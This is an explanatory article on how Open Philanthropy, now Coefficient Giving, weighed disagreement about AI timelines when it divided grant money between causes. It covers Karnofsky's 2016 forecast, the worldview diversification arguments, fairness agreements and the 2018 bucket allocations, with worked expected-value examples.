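# How Open Philanthropy's Budget Categories Handled Disagreement About AI Timelines

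## The foundation, its donors and the question of AI timing

Open Philanthropy is an American organisation that looks for the causes in which a donor's money will do the most good and recommends grants within them. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It supports malaria prevention, vaccine research, better treatment of farm animals, housing reform, and work to reduce the dangers of engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Most of the money comes from a couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana before turning to philanthropy. Tuna worked on the couple's giving from the start.

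Moskovitz co-founded the two companies and ran Asana until 2025. Tuna became president of the couple's foundation in 2011.

Money spent on one of these causes is mostly unavailable to the others, so the organisation needs a way to divide it. The right division depends partly on when, if ever, AI will become powerful enough to transform the world, and nobody knows when that will be.

### Who supplies the money and who decides

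The couple, whose foundation is Good Ventures, wanted to give away their fortune within their lifetimes but had no settled view of where it should go. GiveWell, a research group that recommends charities with strong evidence behind them, was already helping smaller donors decide where to give. In 2011 Good Ventures and GiveWell began a joint project, GiveWell Labs, which, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, set out to learn what a donor with millions or even billions should fund. Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger were among its founders. The project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Karnofsky led it at first, and Berger has been sole chief executive since 2023.

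Good Ventures is the foundation and Open Philanthropy its adviser. Good Ventures has no staff, so Open Philanthropy's employees investigate the grants, but the couple make the final decisions. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, wrote that the organisation recommends grants and does "not ultimately control" the couple's personal resources, though they listen closely to its advice. That advice covers the largest choice, how to split funding between global health and wellbeing and global catastrophic risks (worldwide disasters, such as an engineered pandemic or loss of control over AI). The donors used their authority publicly in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of sub-causes, together less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking, and said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

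The adviser and the donors nevertheless overlap. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs the grantmakers, and Moskovitz, Berger and GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, also sit on it. An outsider cannot tell from a budget change alone whether the staff argued for it or the donors wanted it.

By late 2026 Coefficient Giving had directed more than $8 billion through over 6,000 grants since 2014. The total for 2025 was more than $1 billion, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) attributes over $200 million of it to donors other than Good Ventures. These donors have their own preferences about causes, which makes the totals harder to interpret. If a donor who cares only about lead poisoning gives more, lead's share of the total rises even if no one on the staff has changed their mind. Berger (2025), in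 *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, warned that it was increasingly wrong to picture one unified funder deciding everything from the top.

### Transformative AI, timelines and expected value

The question is when transformative AI will arrive. Open Philanthropy defines this as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers kept mistaking it for something smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences, so the organisation charted six measures of human power and wellbeing across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

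The definition depends on a system's effects, so a system need not resemble a human mind to qualify, and passing every examination would not be enough if economies and lives went on much as before. The definition also leaves some room for people who expect the same course of events to name different years. Open Philanthropy noted that the effects need not be visible by the date in question, as long as developments in AI have more or less locked them in by then, much as the consequences of the industrial revolution may have been all but certain by 1810.

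An AI timeline is a belief about when transformative AI will arrive, usually given as the probability of arrival by various dates. In 2016, Open Philanthropy put the chance of arrival by 2036 at 10 per cent or more. That estimate covers only one date, so two people who both put the chance by 2036 at 10 per cent can still disagree about later dates. One might put it at 15 per cent by 2100, and the other at 90 per cent by 2060. People with "short" timelines put much of their probability on the next few years.

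Each of these percentages is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 100 per cent. A funder can use credences to calculate expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder has one grant left to make. Malaria nets would do 100 units of good whatever happens with AI. A grant to an AI safety group would do 1,000 units of good if transformative AI arrives within ten years, and 20 if it does not. At a credence of 10 per cent in arrival within ten years, the AI grant has an expected value of

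(0.10 × 1,000) + (0.90 × 20) = 118,

which beats the nets. At 5 per cent the sum is 50 + 19 = 69, and the nets win. The two options tie at a credence of about 8 per cent. So a funder can sensibly choose the AI grant while thinking it 90 per cent likely that transformative AI will not come within the decade, and a modest disagreement about dates can decide where all the money goes.

The estimate of 1,000 units is as open to dispute as the 10 per cent. Someone who expects the AI group to achieve only 100 units gets an expected value of 28 at the same credence, and would have no reason to prefer the AI grant even if certain of the date. An apparent disagreement about timelines may therefore be about whether the danger is serious, or whether a grant can do anything about it.

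Real grant decisions are seldom this neat. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that formal calculations for single grants are less helpful when a goal is very hard to measure, such as reducing the chance of catastrophe from bioterrorism, and that its staff rely on comparison and ranking by judgement. A credence can affect such a ranking even if nobody writes it down.

### Four channels from dates to grants

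Views on AI timing most directly affect how valuable AI work seems. In 2024 Berger wrote that continued rapid advances had led him to expect more transformative outcomes from AI, which made avoiding bad ones seem more important. Some of his colleagues had assumed all along that such advances were highly likely, so they had less to revise. The donors' beliefs also matter. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 Stanford PACS interview, Tuna said that her heart had long been in global health, and that watching AI progress for years and trusting the colleagues closest to it had made the urgency real to her.

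A person may become more confident that transformative AI will ever arrive, or may stay equally confident but expect it sooner. These changes are easy to confuse. The first raises the stakes, while the second brings the danger nearer without making it larger, which matters more for the pace of spending.

A funder that spreads a fixed sum evenly over thirty years will have spent a sixth of it after five. If transformative AI arrives in year five, the rest will come too late to help anyone prepare. But money spent in a hurry may go to weak projects, and a funder that waits can learn which projects work. In 2025, Berger said that whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster on AI risks was a central and open question, and that the answer depended largely on whether good projects could absorb the money quickly.

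AI timelines also affect which projects can finish before they are needed. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows; by early 2025 it was training more than 100 people a year. A funder convinced that transformative AI was two years away would have had little reason to make such a grant. Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president, argued in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that organisations need calendar time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. She also thought most of the AI work would be worth doing even if timelines turn out to be long. Short timelines do not always favour quick projects. Staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that as their timelines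 shortened, they put more effort into filling critical gaps for which no good applications had come in, even though this takes far more staff time per dollar.

Finally, AI timelines can affect the value of work that has nothing to do with AI. A bed net protects a child this season, while early research on a vaccine may take fifteen years to save anyone. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a 2026 call for work on global health under transformative AI, raises the possibility that AI could compress decades of biomedical progress into a few years. In that case, AI might overtake the vaccine project before it delivered anything. Other slow work would become more valuable, because new treatments would still need clinical trials and regulators in poor countries, and those take years to set up.

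Growth in wealth could matter as much as new medicine. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving reasoned that transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could make people so much richer that they need less health aid later, which is a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner. The argument depends heavily on the condition about safety. The same announcement disclosed that Berger and Otis Reid, who runs the global health and wellbeing work, have different timelines, though they still had to settle on one budget.

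### A worldview, an estimate or a trigger

There are at least three ways to turn a disagreement like theirs into a division of money.

One approach is to treat a belief about timelines as a worldview, which Open Philanthropy defines as a highly debatable set of moral, empirical and methodological beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. Under its policy of worldview diversification, it allocates substantial money to each worldview it finds plausible. A share of capital set aside for a worldview is a "bucket". If short timelines were a worldview, the people who held them would have a bucket to spend by their own standards, without first having to persuade the sceptics. The clearest evidence of this approach would be a document that justifies a bucket by a belief about timelines. Weaker evidence would be a share of money that stayed steady while average opinion about timelines changed.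 An AI budget alone proves little, because people with very different timelines may support one out of concern for future generations or because they think the danger is large.

Alternatively, the organisation can combine everyone's views into one probability and use it in an estimate, as in the example of the nets. Sceptics then lower the probability, believers raise it, and no view has its own budget. A published probability used to compare AI grants with health grants would be strong evidence of this approach, as would budgets that grow or shrink roughly in step with that probability. The lack of a calculation is only weak evidence against it, because staff do so much of the ranking by judgement.

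The remaining possibility is that the foundation keeps its buckets but moves money between them when AI timelines change. The best evidence for this would be a rule, written in advance, stating how much money moves and when. The next best would be a transfer that the people in charge attributed at the time to a change in their timelines. Explanations they gave years later are weaker evidence, and spending figures without any explanation are weaker still.

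Spending figures are especially affected by factors other than views on AI timing. When Coefficient Giving accelerated its giving in July 2026, its first reason was growth in expected future funding. Progress in AI was a secondary factor, and Good Ventures' long-standing wish to spend faster came third. Nearly every fund had a larger budget that year, so a rise in AI grants does not necessarily mean that other causes received less.

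Team names are also weak evidence of how the foundation handles disagreement about timelines. Coefficient Giving now has a team that plans for transformative AI arriving within the next few years, alongside AI teams that spread their grants across many possible dates. From the outside, that team could be a small protected bucket for people with short timelines or an ordinary hedge, sized to the chance that they are right. The difference would show if opinion swung back towards later dates, because a hedge would then shrink while a protected bucket would keep its money.

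## The 2016 decision to make AI a priority

The estimate of at least 10 per cent by 2036 comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Karnofsky published on 6 May 2016. He led Open Philanthropy at the time and was preparing readers for a decision to make AI risk a major priority that year. The post shows how a belief about timelines affected the organisation's priorities before December, when it published its rules for dividing money between worldviews.

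### From sceptic to advocate

Karnofsky had been skeptical for years. In 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, he met people who shared the concerns of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small group worried that a powerful AI might pursue goals at odds with human values. In a personal account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled finding the idea fascinating and accepting that such systems were possible. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the idea, and he assumed that experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to make. In a 2012 critique of MIRI, he guessed that the missing counterargument might be that future AI could work as a "tool" that gives people information, rather than as an "agent" that acts on its own goals.

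Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know more people in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the question and had no particular reason for dismissing it. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case much like MIRI's in the book *Superintelligence*, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it drew much favourable attention, and none of the researchers he saw criticise it used his tool argument. Reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that researchers had no hidden counterarguments. No field had real expertise on the subject, so the experts' silence had been very weak evidence against MIRI's case.

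An earlier short investigation by Open Philanthropy had said only that AI able to do most human cognitive tasks might plausibly arrive "some time this century". Karnofsky already accepted the danger as real by early 2015, and over the rest of that year he changed his mind about how soon transformative AI might come. His account covers the change about timing in a single sentence. A shorter version, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), calls his move from sceptic to advocate a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to take on the work. He thought this appropriate because the organisation had deliberately given individual leaders' views great weight.

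### What "at least 10 per cent" meant

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more with moderate robustness, and at 1 per cent or more with high robustness. He meant that he was fairly, though not highly, confident that a maximally thorough investigation of the question would produce an estimate of at least 10 per cent, and highly confident that it would produce one of at least 1 per cent.

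Both figures are lower bounds, so someone who privately put the probability at 40 per cent could have agreed with each. They also apply to a broad range of systems, because the more detailed definition of transformative AI that Karnofsky used for forecasting could be met in any of three ways. A system could do all the work needed from human scientists to develop a technology that transforms the world. It could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages as of 2016. Or it could be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives a comparable change.

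Karnofsky had reason to care about robustness because he had long objected to "Pascal's Mugging", the style of argument in which a vast payoff seems to justify acting on even a tiny, unsupported probability. He wrote that showing nobody can rule an event out does not make it reasonably likely. He thought his 10 per cent estimate for AI was different because his inquiries could have produced a lower number and had not. For comparison, he put the chance of meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5 per cent or less. He expected that bringing his AI estimate below 10 per cent would take at least six to twelve months of further work or new information.

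### Surveys, hardware and three advisers

For the published evidence, Karnofsky relied on a 2016 review by his colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who had followed the small field of AI forecasting since 2011. Muehlhauser thought most surveys of experts had serious flaws, usually because the respondents were enthusiasts or people outside AI. The best was one that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2014. They asked the 100 most cited living AI scientists when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

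| Chance that the machine exists | Median year given | Mean year given |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50 per cent | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90 per cent | 2070 | 2168 |

Both dates in the top row fall before 2036, and Karnofsky considered this machine mostly a more demanding target than transformative AI, so at face value the survey supports his figure. But he gave the survey little weight because he believed the scientists had not thought carefully about their answers. Their dates could be too early, because people who respond to such surveys may be unusually keen on the technology, or too late, because they may have overlooked how fast money and researchers were entering the field.

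Trends in computing were even weaker evidence. The usual method is to estimate how much computation a human brain performs and work out when the same amount will be affordable. One version implied that it already cost about $3 an hour, while another gave a date between 2042 and 2087. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to expected software to be the main obstacle. The hardware dates roughly matched the surveys, but many of the experts surveyed had probably seen the hardware forecasts before giving their own.

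Muehlhauser's 70 per cent confidence interval for the arrival of human-level AI ran from 10 to 120 years. If the remaining 30 per cent is split evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave a 15 per cent chance of arrival within a decade, yet he wrote in the same review that he confidently expected no such machine in that time. He acknowledged that the numbers were loose. He had also noticed that when he persuaded someone on a specific point, such as what to learn from past forecasts that failed, that person's overall estimate seldom changed, and he suspected that the same might be true of his own. If so, two colleagues could settle every argument they had voiced and still disagree about the date.

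Karnofsky put much more weight on long conversations with three technical advisers, all close friends: Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who worked at Google Brain, and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford. They discussed whether progress would need many specialised insights or only a few general ones. Recent results gave some support to the second possibility. Deep learning, which trains layered networks on large amounts of data, had helped cut the best error rate in a standard image-recognition contest from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.6 per cent in 2015. A trained person's error rate was 5.1 per cent. The same general approach was improving speech recognition and had helped a program beat a leading Go player. Karnofsky thought it was a real possibility that one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality would be enough.

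The three advisers and three other early-career researchers then listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could manage and AI could not. The list did not look especially long, many of the problems might share solutions, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. Together, the six researchers' subjective views implied at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. This was also Karnofsky's headline forecast, so his number was close to a report of their views, and he used the surveys and trends to check that nothing flatly contradicted them. He had not published the list, and he wrote that readers could reach his view of it only by becoming experts or finding advisers they trusted as much as he trusted his.

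### How the forecast affected priorities

Karnofsky wrote that without the forecast, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but with lower priority. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his companion post from the same year, said this would hold even if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years were negligible. The decision to work on AI at all therefore rested mainly on other grounds.

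In 2016 the extra priority meant staff time more than money. Few grants were ready to make, and senior staff hours were scarcer than funds, so Open Philanthropy committed more of those hours to AI than to any other focus area and planned to review the choice after about a year. No formula linked the 10 per cent to a number of hours or dollars, and neither post says what Open Philanthropy would have done if the forecast had been 5 or 30 per cent. The forecast was used to show that the probability was above a threshold. A lower bound is enough for that, whereas an expected-value calculation needs a best guess. Karnofsky did not say exactly where the threshold was.

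The companion post judged AI by Open Philanthropy's usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Timing mainly affected the importance criterion. Karnofsky argued that the stakes were so much higher than in any US policy cause he had examined that they outweighed a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years" discount. This is expected-value reasoning, though he put a number only on the probability. He treated 20 years as urgent because philanthropy often works best when it helps organisations and research fields grow, which can take decades.

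Timelines also affected tractability. Karnofsky used to think that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that technical safety work done now would probably be useless. That worry is weaker if the technology may be only 20 years away. But after more conversations about specific technical problems, he had also come to believe that much of the work was worth doing regardless of timelines. Neglectedness was mostly unrelated to timelines. Only a few organisations focused on the risks, they had little contact with mainstream AI researchers, and he knew of no private funder comparable to Elon Musk, who was by then concentrating on OpenAI.

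The decision came closest to treating timelines as an estimate, since Karnofsky used a probability to rank AI against other causes. The probability was his own. He called his views fairly representative of those of colleagues working on AI, but neither post gives a range or an average of staff estimates. His essay *Hits-based Giving*, on Open Philanthropy's approach to risky grants, explains why he was wary of averaging. He argued that a compromise among many people tends to be defensible but is unlikely to be extraordinary, so it is better to have few people setting strategy. A colleague with much longer timelines had no protected budget, and the way to change the decision was to persuade Karnofsky or Tuna, who both had to approve grants.

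### The objection about friends

Karnofsky acknowledged that his three advisers were junior, unrepresentative of the field and friends of his, and he listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. To test his views, Open Philanthropy asked to speak with 35 AI researchers it did not know well, and had held 25 of these conversations by the time of the companion post. About three quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private companies. Staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but several prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who agreed had not thought much about the risks. Their general support is therefore weak evidence about AI timelines.

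In *Hits-based Giving*, Karnofsky replied that a rule against taking advice from friends would exclude some of the people whose judgement he valued most. His proposed safeguards included telling decision-makers about relevant relationships and consulting staff who had none. He also argued that a few exceptional projects may account for most of a funder's impact, so missing one could reduce that impact more than backing several failures. That argument supports grants better than it supports forecasts. One spectacular success can make up for many failed grants, but it can't correct a probability taken from a biased group, and in this case such a probability helped justify the decision.

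Outsiders also had few ways to check. A footnote to the May post disclosed that Good Ventures had invested in Vicarious, one of the AI companies whose fundraising Karnofsky cited as a sign of growth in the field. But in August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it worked with. Critics have since pointed to its $30 million grant to OpenAI that year, when Amodei worked there and was advising Open Philanthropy. Amodei now runs the AI company Anthropic, which Karnofsky has joined, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Their careers suggest that Karnofsky's advisers were well informed but not impartial.

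Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argued that Open Philanthropy's timelines had been too long and its estimates of danger too low, and that conceding a 10 per cent chance by 2036 was no excuse. He compared this to a well-dressed expert telling passengers on a sinking ship that it had a 10 per cent chance of going down within the week. One commenter disagreed in a long reply, writing that the vast majority of people around 2016 to 2020 thought human-level AI was far away, and that Open Philanthropy had put serious effort into the chance that it was not, which looked like "a great call in hindsight". Yudkowsky was comparing Open Philanthropy with people who were already alarmed, while the commenter was comparing it with everyone else.

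### The forecast in late 2026

The forecast period has more than nine years left, and 10 per cent now looks far too low as a best guess, though sound as a minimum. In mid-2026 Mo Putera summarised an informal survey in which 125 blog readers estimated when AI would be able to do 90 per cent of that year's knowledge-work jobs. The median among those working in forecasting, policy or safety was 2028. This is a small, self-selected group, and respondents who worked on AI capabilities or research expected it to take another eight years before such systems were doing half the work. However, AI would meet Karnofsky's detailed definition once it was able to do enough of the world's paid work, even if employers had not yet adopted it.

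Higher estimates were available at the time. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post described a 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group in Oxford, in which eight people each drew a probability curve for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The middle of their median dates was 2034. If transformative AI does arrive by 2036, anyone who gave it a 50 per cent chance will have forecast better than someone who gave it 10. Karnofsky's forecast is hard to score either way because he qualified it with "at least".

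## The 2016 and 2018 rules for dividing money between worldviews

Ranking AI above other causes did not settle how much money each should get. In 2016 Open Philanthropy could put that question off because it had enough money to make every grant its staff thought strong, but it expected to give far more in later years. That December, Karnofsky (2016) argued in *Worldview Diversification* that a large funder should put significant resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible. In January 2018 Open Philanthropy published a longer update on how it chose between causes, with tentative figures for dividing the money.

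### What could count as a worldview

A worldview is made up of debatable beliefs, which Karnofsky thought might be impossible to evaluate. These beliefs may concern facts, morality or method, though the three are hard to separate in practice. One moral question is how much a chicken's suffering matters. A mostly factual question is whether anyone today can predictably affect the far future, and a question of method is whether to act on a calculation built from poorly grounded probabilities.

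A footnote to *Worldview diversification* describes someone who agrees that the far future outweighs everything else but favours measurable help today because they think our effects on the far future are too hard to predict. That person shares the values of many funders of work on global catastrophic risks but has a different worldview.

Taken literally, Open Philanthropy's definition of a worldview could include short AI timelines, because they are debatable, hard to check in advance and favour particular grants. But Karnofsky's examples were all whole approaches to charity rather than forecasts, and someone could move their date for transformative AI from 2040 to 2060 without abandoning any of them.

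### Backing several when one looks best

The alternative to dividing the money is to give it all to the worldview that looks best. Karnofsky took this option seriously, and his figures show why. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, could prevent the loss of a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies could spare more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen gains two years that are 25 per cent better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at one cent each.

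Someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a person's must then think the campaigns 10,000 times as good as the nets. Someone who values the person's year 100 times as much must still think the campaigns 100 times as good, while someone who gives hens no moral weight must think the campaigns worthless. Only a narrow range of moral weights for hens makes the two about equal.

Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to be risk neutral, accepting a high chance of achieving nothing if the expected value was high enough. He did not think a foundation should diversify for the reason investors do, which is to avoid ruin, because a foundation whose grants all fail suffers no comparable penalty.

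His case rested on deep uncertainty and diminishing returns. For causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, he guessed that spending ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and that a certain sum would do 5 units of good if spent on the best and 1 unit if spent on any of the other nine. A funder with ten such sums could achieve

spread evenly: 5 + (9 × 1) = 14

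all on the best: 2 × 5 = 10

so spreading does 1.4 times as much good. The result depends on the size of the gap. If the best worldview were nine times as good as the others, the two strategies would tie, and beyond that concentration would win. The arithmetic does not favour equal shares either. If the same curve held for budgets of every size, the most productive division would give the best worldview about 53 per cent of the money and achieve nearly 16 units.

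Karnofsky also allowed for mistakes. Suppose one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. Spreading the money then achieves at least 1,008 units. A funder that concentrates has a one-in-ten chance of having picked the 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of having picked the dud, so its expected result is

2 × (0.10 × 1,000 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.80 × 5) = 208.

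The argument's weak point is its assumption that the worldviews look close in value to begin with. Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude, and his figures for hens suggest gaps of that size. He replied that once he accounted for doubts about his whole method of estimating, the plausible worldviews seemed to him roughly similar in value.

Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy who worked on how to divide its budget, disagreed about what diminishing returns could justify. She said in a January 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, that they explain spreading money within a worldview much better than between worldviews. Someone who thinks the future is ten to thirty orders of magnitude larger than the present will nearly always prefer a long shot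 at improving it to buying another bed net, even if they have to save the money until a chance appears. Diminishing returns are therefore a good reason to fund pandemic work alongside AI, but a poor reason to fund malaria nets as well.

Karnofsky's other main argument does not require the worldviews to be comparable. He imagined that each worldview belongs to a different person, and that no amount of learning would reconcile these people's values. They negotiate before knowing how much money each will have. He called this a kind of "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing the rules of a society without knowing one's own place in it. They might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more money than the rest will spend some of it on the others' causes, up to the point where returns fall sharply.

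If one of ten negotiators receives a tenfold fortune, they keep a tenth of it and give up half the good that the whole sum would have done by their own standards. In return, each negotiator gets a share if someone else becomes rich. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares the deal to friends buying lottery tickets and agreeing to split the winnings.

The two arguments imply different responses to news about AI timelines. If worldviews are competing guesses about how to do the most good, news that makes AI work more valuable is a reason to give it a larger share of the total budget. If they are more like people with claims on the money, the news changes how the long-termists spend their own share, but they have no claim on anyone else's unless the original bargain provided for that. Karnofsky used both arguments without choosing between them.

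He also had practical reasons to diversify. Open Philanthropy's views might change within ten years, and it could expand quickly into a newly favoured cause if it already had staff there. He did not think any of this applied to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

### A common measure or separate buckets

In the 2018 update, Karnofsky named three leading worldviews. Long-termists judge grants by how much they improve the odds of a good long-run future for civilisation. Human-centric near-termists judge them by how much they improve people's lives over a shorter period. Animal-inclusive near-termists consider a similar period but give animals significant moral weight. Long-termists can also disagree about animals, but Karnofsky thought both sides would make nearly the same grants, so he did not give them separate buckets.

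The "default approach" in the update is to estimate the good done by every grant in a common unit and fund the best. It handles uncertainty by assigning probabilities. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a chicken matters 1 per cent as much as a person, and a 50 per cent chance that it doesn't matter at all, its expected weight is 0.5 per cent of a person's. Other things equal, a grant that helps 300,000 chickens is then better than one that helps 1,000 people, but a grant that helps 100,000 chickens is worse.

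The calculation above fixes the value of a person and lets the value of a chicken vary, but the result depends on that choice. If the value of a chicken is fixed instead, a person is worth 100 chickens on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view. The average is also astronomical, so the calculation favors people almost regardless of the probabilities. The advice reverses even though the beliefs are the same. Karnofsky found it more intuitive to fix the value of a person, but he knew of no clear principle for choosing.

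Some near-termists are suspicious of unusual conclusions drawn from speculation about the distant future. Karnofsky also thought it was question-begging to test that suspicion with an expected-value calculation, because the calculation uses a speculative figure for the value of future generations that is so large it usually decides the result. He expected the default approach to put nearly all the money into one worldview, probably the long-termist one, which would leave Open Philanthropy with grants whose effects it could seldom observe or learn from.

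The alternative, the "diversifying approach", divides capital into buckets and judges each bucket's grants by different criteria. Karnofsky thought dividing it equally was blunt and unprincipled, though it avoided many of the problems with a common unit.

Karnofsky left open the basic question of whether Open Philanthropy should treat worldviews as agents with different goals, which make trades and agreements, or as empirical beliefs to which it assigns probabilities in an expected-value calculation. A footnote about animals suggests how he would have handled a purely factual dispute. Some people leave animals out of their calculations because they believe animals are not conscious in a morally relevant way. Karnofsky thought the evidence could not justify high confidence in that belief, and that the default approach was the right way to handle the uncertainty. The human-centric bucket was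 for people with other reasons, such as a special obligation to humans or a distrust of explicit estimates of moral weight.

By the same reasoning, a dispute about the date of transformative AI belongs inside a calculation, because two long-termists who disagree about the date can still measure grants in the same unit, the reduction in the risk of catastrophe. A sceptic who rejects all long-range forecasting as unreliable is harder to place, because that objection is about method. But such a person may already be a near-termist in Karnofsky's sense, and so would already have a bucket and not need one based on AI timelines.

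### How large each bucket should be

The simplest rule is to divide the money in proportion to the credence in each worldview. Karnofsky suggested measuring credence as something like the probability that a person would endorse the worldview after an extensive process of reflection. If that probability were 80 per cent for worldview A and 20 per cent for worldview B, A would get 80 per cent of the money and B would get 20 per cent.

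He then adjusted for "value at stake". Suppose giving opportunities are 1,000 times as good if B is correct as if A is correct. A single expected-value calculation gives A 0.80 × 1 = 0.8 and B 0.20 × 1,000 = 200, so all of the money goes to B. Open Philanthropy expected to compromise by giving a worldview like B more than its credence alone would justify but much less than all of the money. It gave no formula for the compromise.

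Fairness agreements are another adjustment. Karnofsky imagined long-termists and near-termists making a deal based on the risk that civilisation permanently collapses within the next 100 years. Long-termist buckets would receive more than their original allocation if the risk rose above X per cent, and near-termist buckets would receive more if it fell below a lower level, Y per cent. Both sides could benefit in expectation, since each would have more money when it could do the most with it.

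Nobody had made such a deal, so Open Philanthropy would have to imagine the parties agreeing to it before they knew anything about the major risks, and then enforce it using what is known now. Money moves towards long-termists if the risks are larger, or the opportunities to reduce them are better, than one would reasonably have expected beforehand.

A related rule, the "outlier opportunities" principle, applies to individual grants. Suppose a foundation has $100 million, and a dollar spent on hens does as much good as 5 years of improved human life. The usual human charities need $500 to improve one year. The foundation then finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million. At 2 years per dollar, the treatment is 1,000 times as good as the usual human charity but less than half as good as spending the money on hens. Karnofsky thought there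 was a strong intuitive case for funding it anyway, because it would do extraordinary good by the standards of the worldview that favors humans, with only an ordinary loss by the standards of the one that favors hens.

The update set out the likely results:

| Purpose | Expected recommendation |
|---|---|
| Long-termist buckets together | At least 50 per cent of available capital |
| "Straightforward charity", mainly GiveWell's recommendations | About 10 per cent of available capital |
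| Policy work | At least $50 million a year |
| Scientific research | At least $50 million a year |
| Farm animal welfare | A substantial share, with no cut to the existing commitment |

These categories can overlap. Research on pandemics, for example, may count as both science and long-termist work. The 10 per cent for straightforward charity was there because Karnofsky wanted some giving that was unmistakably driven by a desire to help the less fortunate, not because a worldview called for it. He thought that a version of himself less steeped in subjects like AI risk would distrust him without it. The 10 per cent was a minimum, so Open Philanthropy would add money only if its other buckets gave GiveWell's charities less than that.

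It split this money into two equal parts, 5 per cent of each year's total giving and 5 per cent of all available capital. GiveWell could suggest spending the second part quickly or slowly. It chose a pace close to the fastest on offer, which would have used up the second part in about five years if repeated. Good Ventures' 2017 allocation to GiveWell's top charities was $75 million.

For the larger division, staff would write down their preferred shares and credences, discuss the differences and perhaps calculate medians. Good Ventures would then decide. A colleague with unusual AI timelines could influence the result through the figures they entered, but would not control any money.

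Open Philanthropy also intended to change budgets slowly. Specialist staff and grantees need stable funding, so moving a cause's budget to a new target might take several years, especially if the budget was being cut. A budget that stays the same for a year or two after opinion about AI has changed is therefore poor evidence that the money was protected.

### Where AI timing enters

The update uses AI as an example of how a fairness agreement would work. Karnofsky wrote that if Open Philanthropy's views on transformative AI were correct, the present would seem to be "something of an outlier" in its opportunities to affect the long-run future. People who made the agreement without knowing which century they would live in would have wanted long-termists to have more money in a century like this one. Good Ventures gave a broader version of this reason, citing recent advances in powerful technologies.

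So beliefs about AI helped determine both the size of the long-termist share and how to spend it. Karnofsky had other reasons for recommending at least half: the enormous value at stake in future generations, other funders' neglect of global catastrophic risks, and expected support for the work from both human-centric and animal-inclusive long-termists. The update does not quantify the influence of beliefs about AI, so readers cannot work out from it what the share would have been if he had expected transformative AI in 2100.

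His sample deal is also fairly insensitive to dates because it depends on the risk of collapse over 100 years. If new evidence brings transformative AI forward from 2080 to 2040 without making it more dangerous, that risk stays about the same and no money shifts. Money shifts only if the earlier date raises the danger by leaving less time to prepare, or if the parties have agreed to count urgency or unusually good grants separately.

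Cotra imagined people with different worldviews who each receive a third of the money before learning any relevant facts. They then discover that the greatest threat to humanity is an asteroid with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone. She said it would seem unfair for the long-termists to keep their full third, because before learning this they would have given up money in very safe worlds to get more in very dangerous ones.

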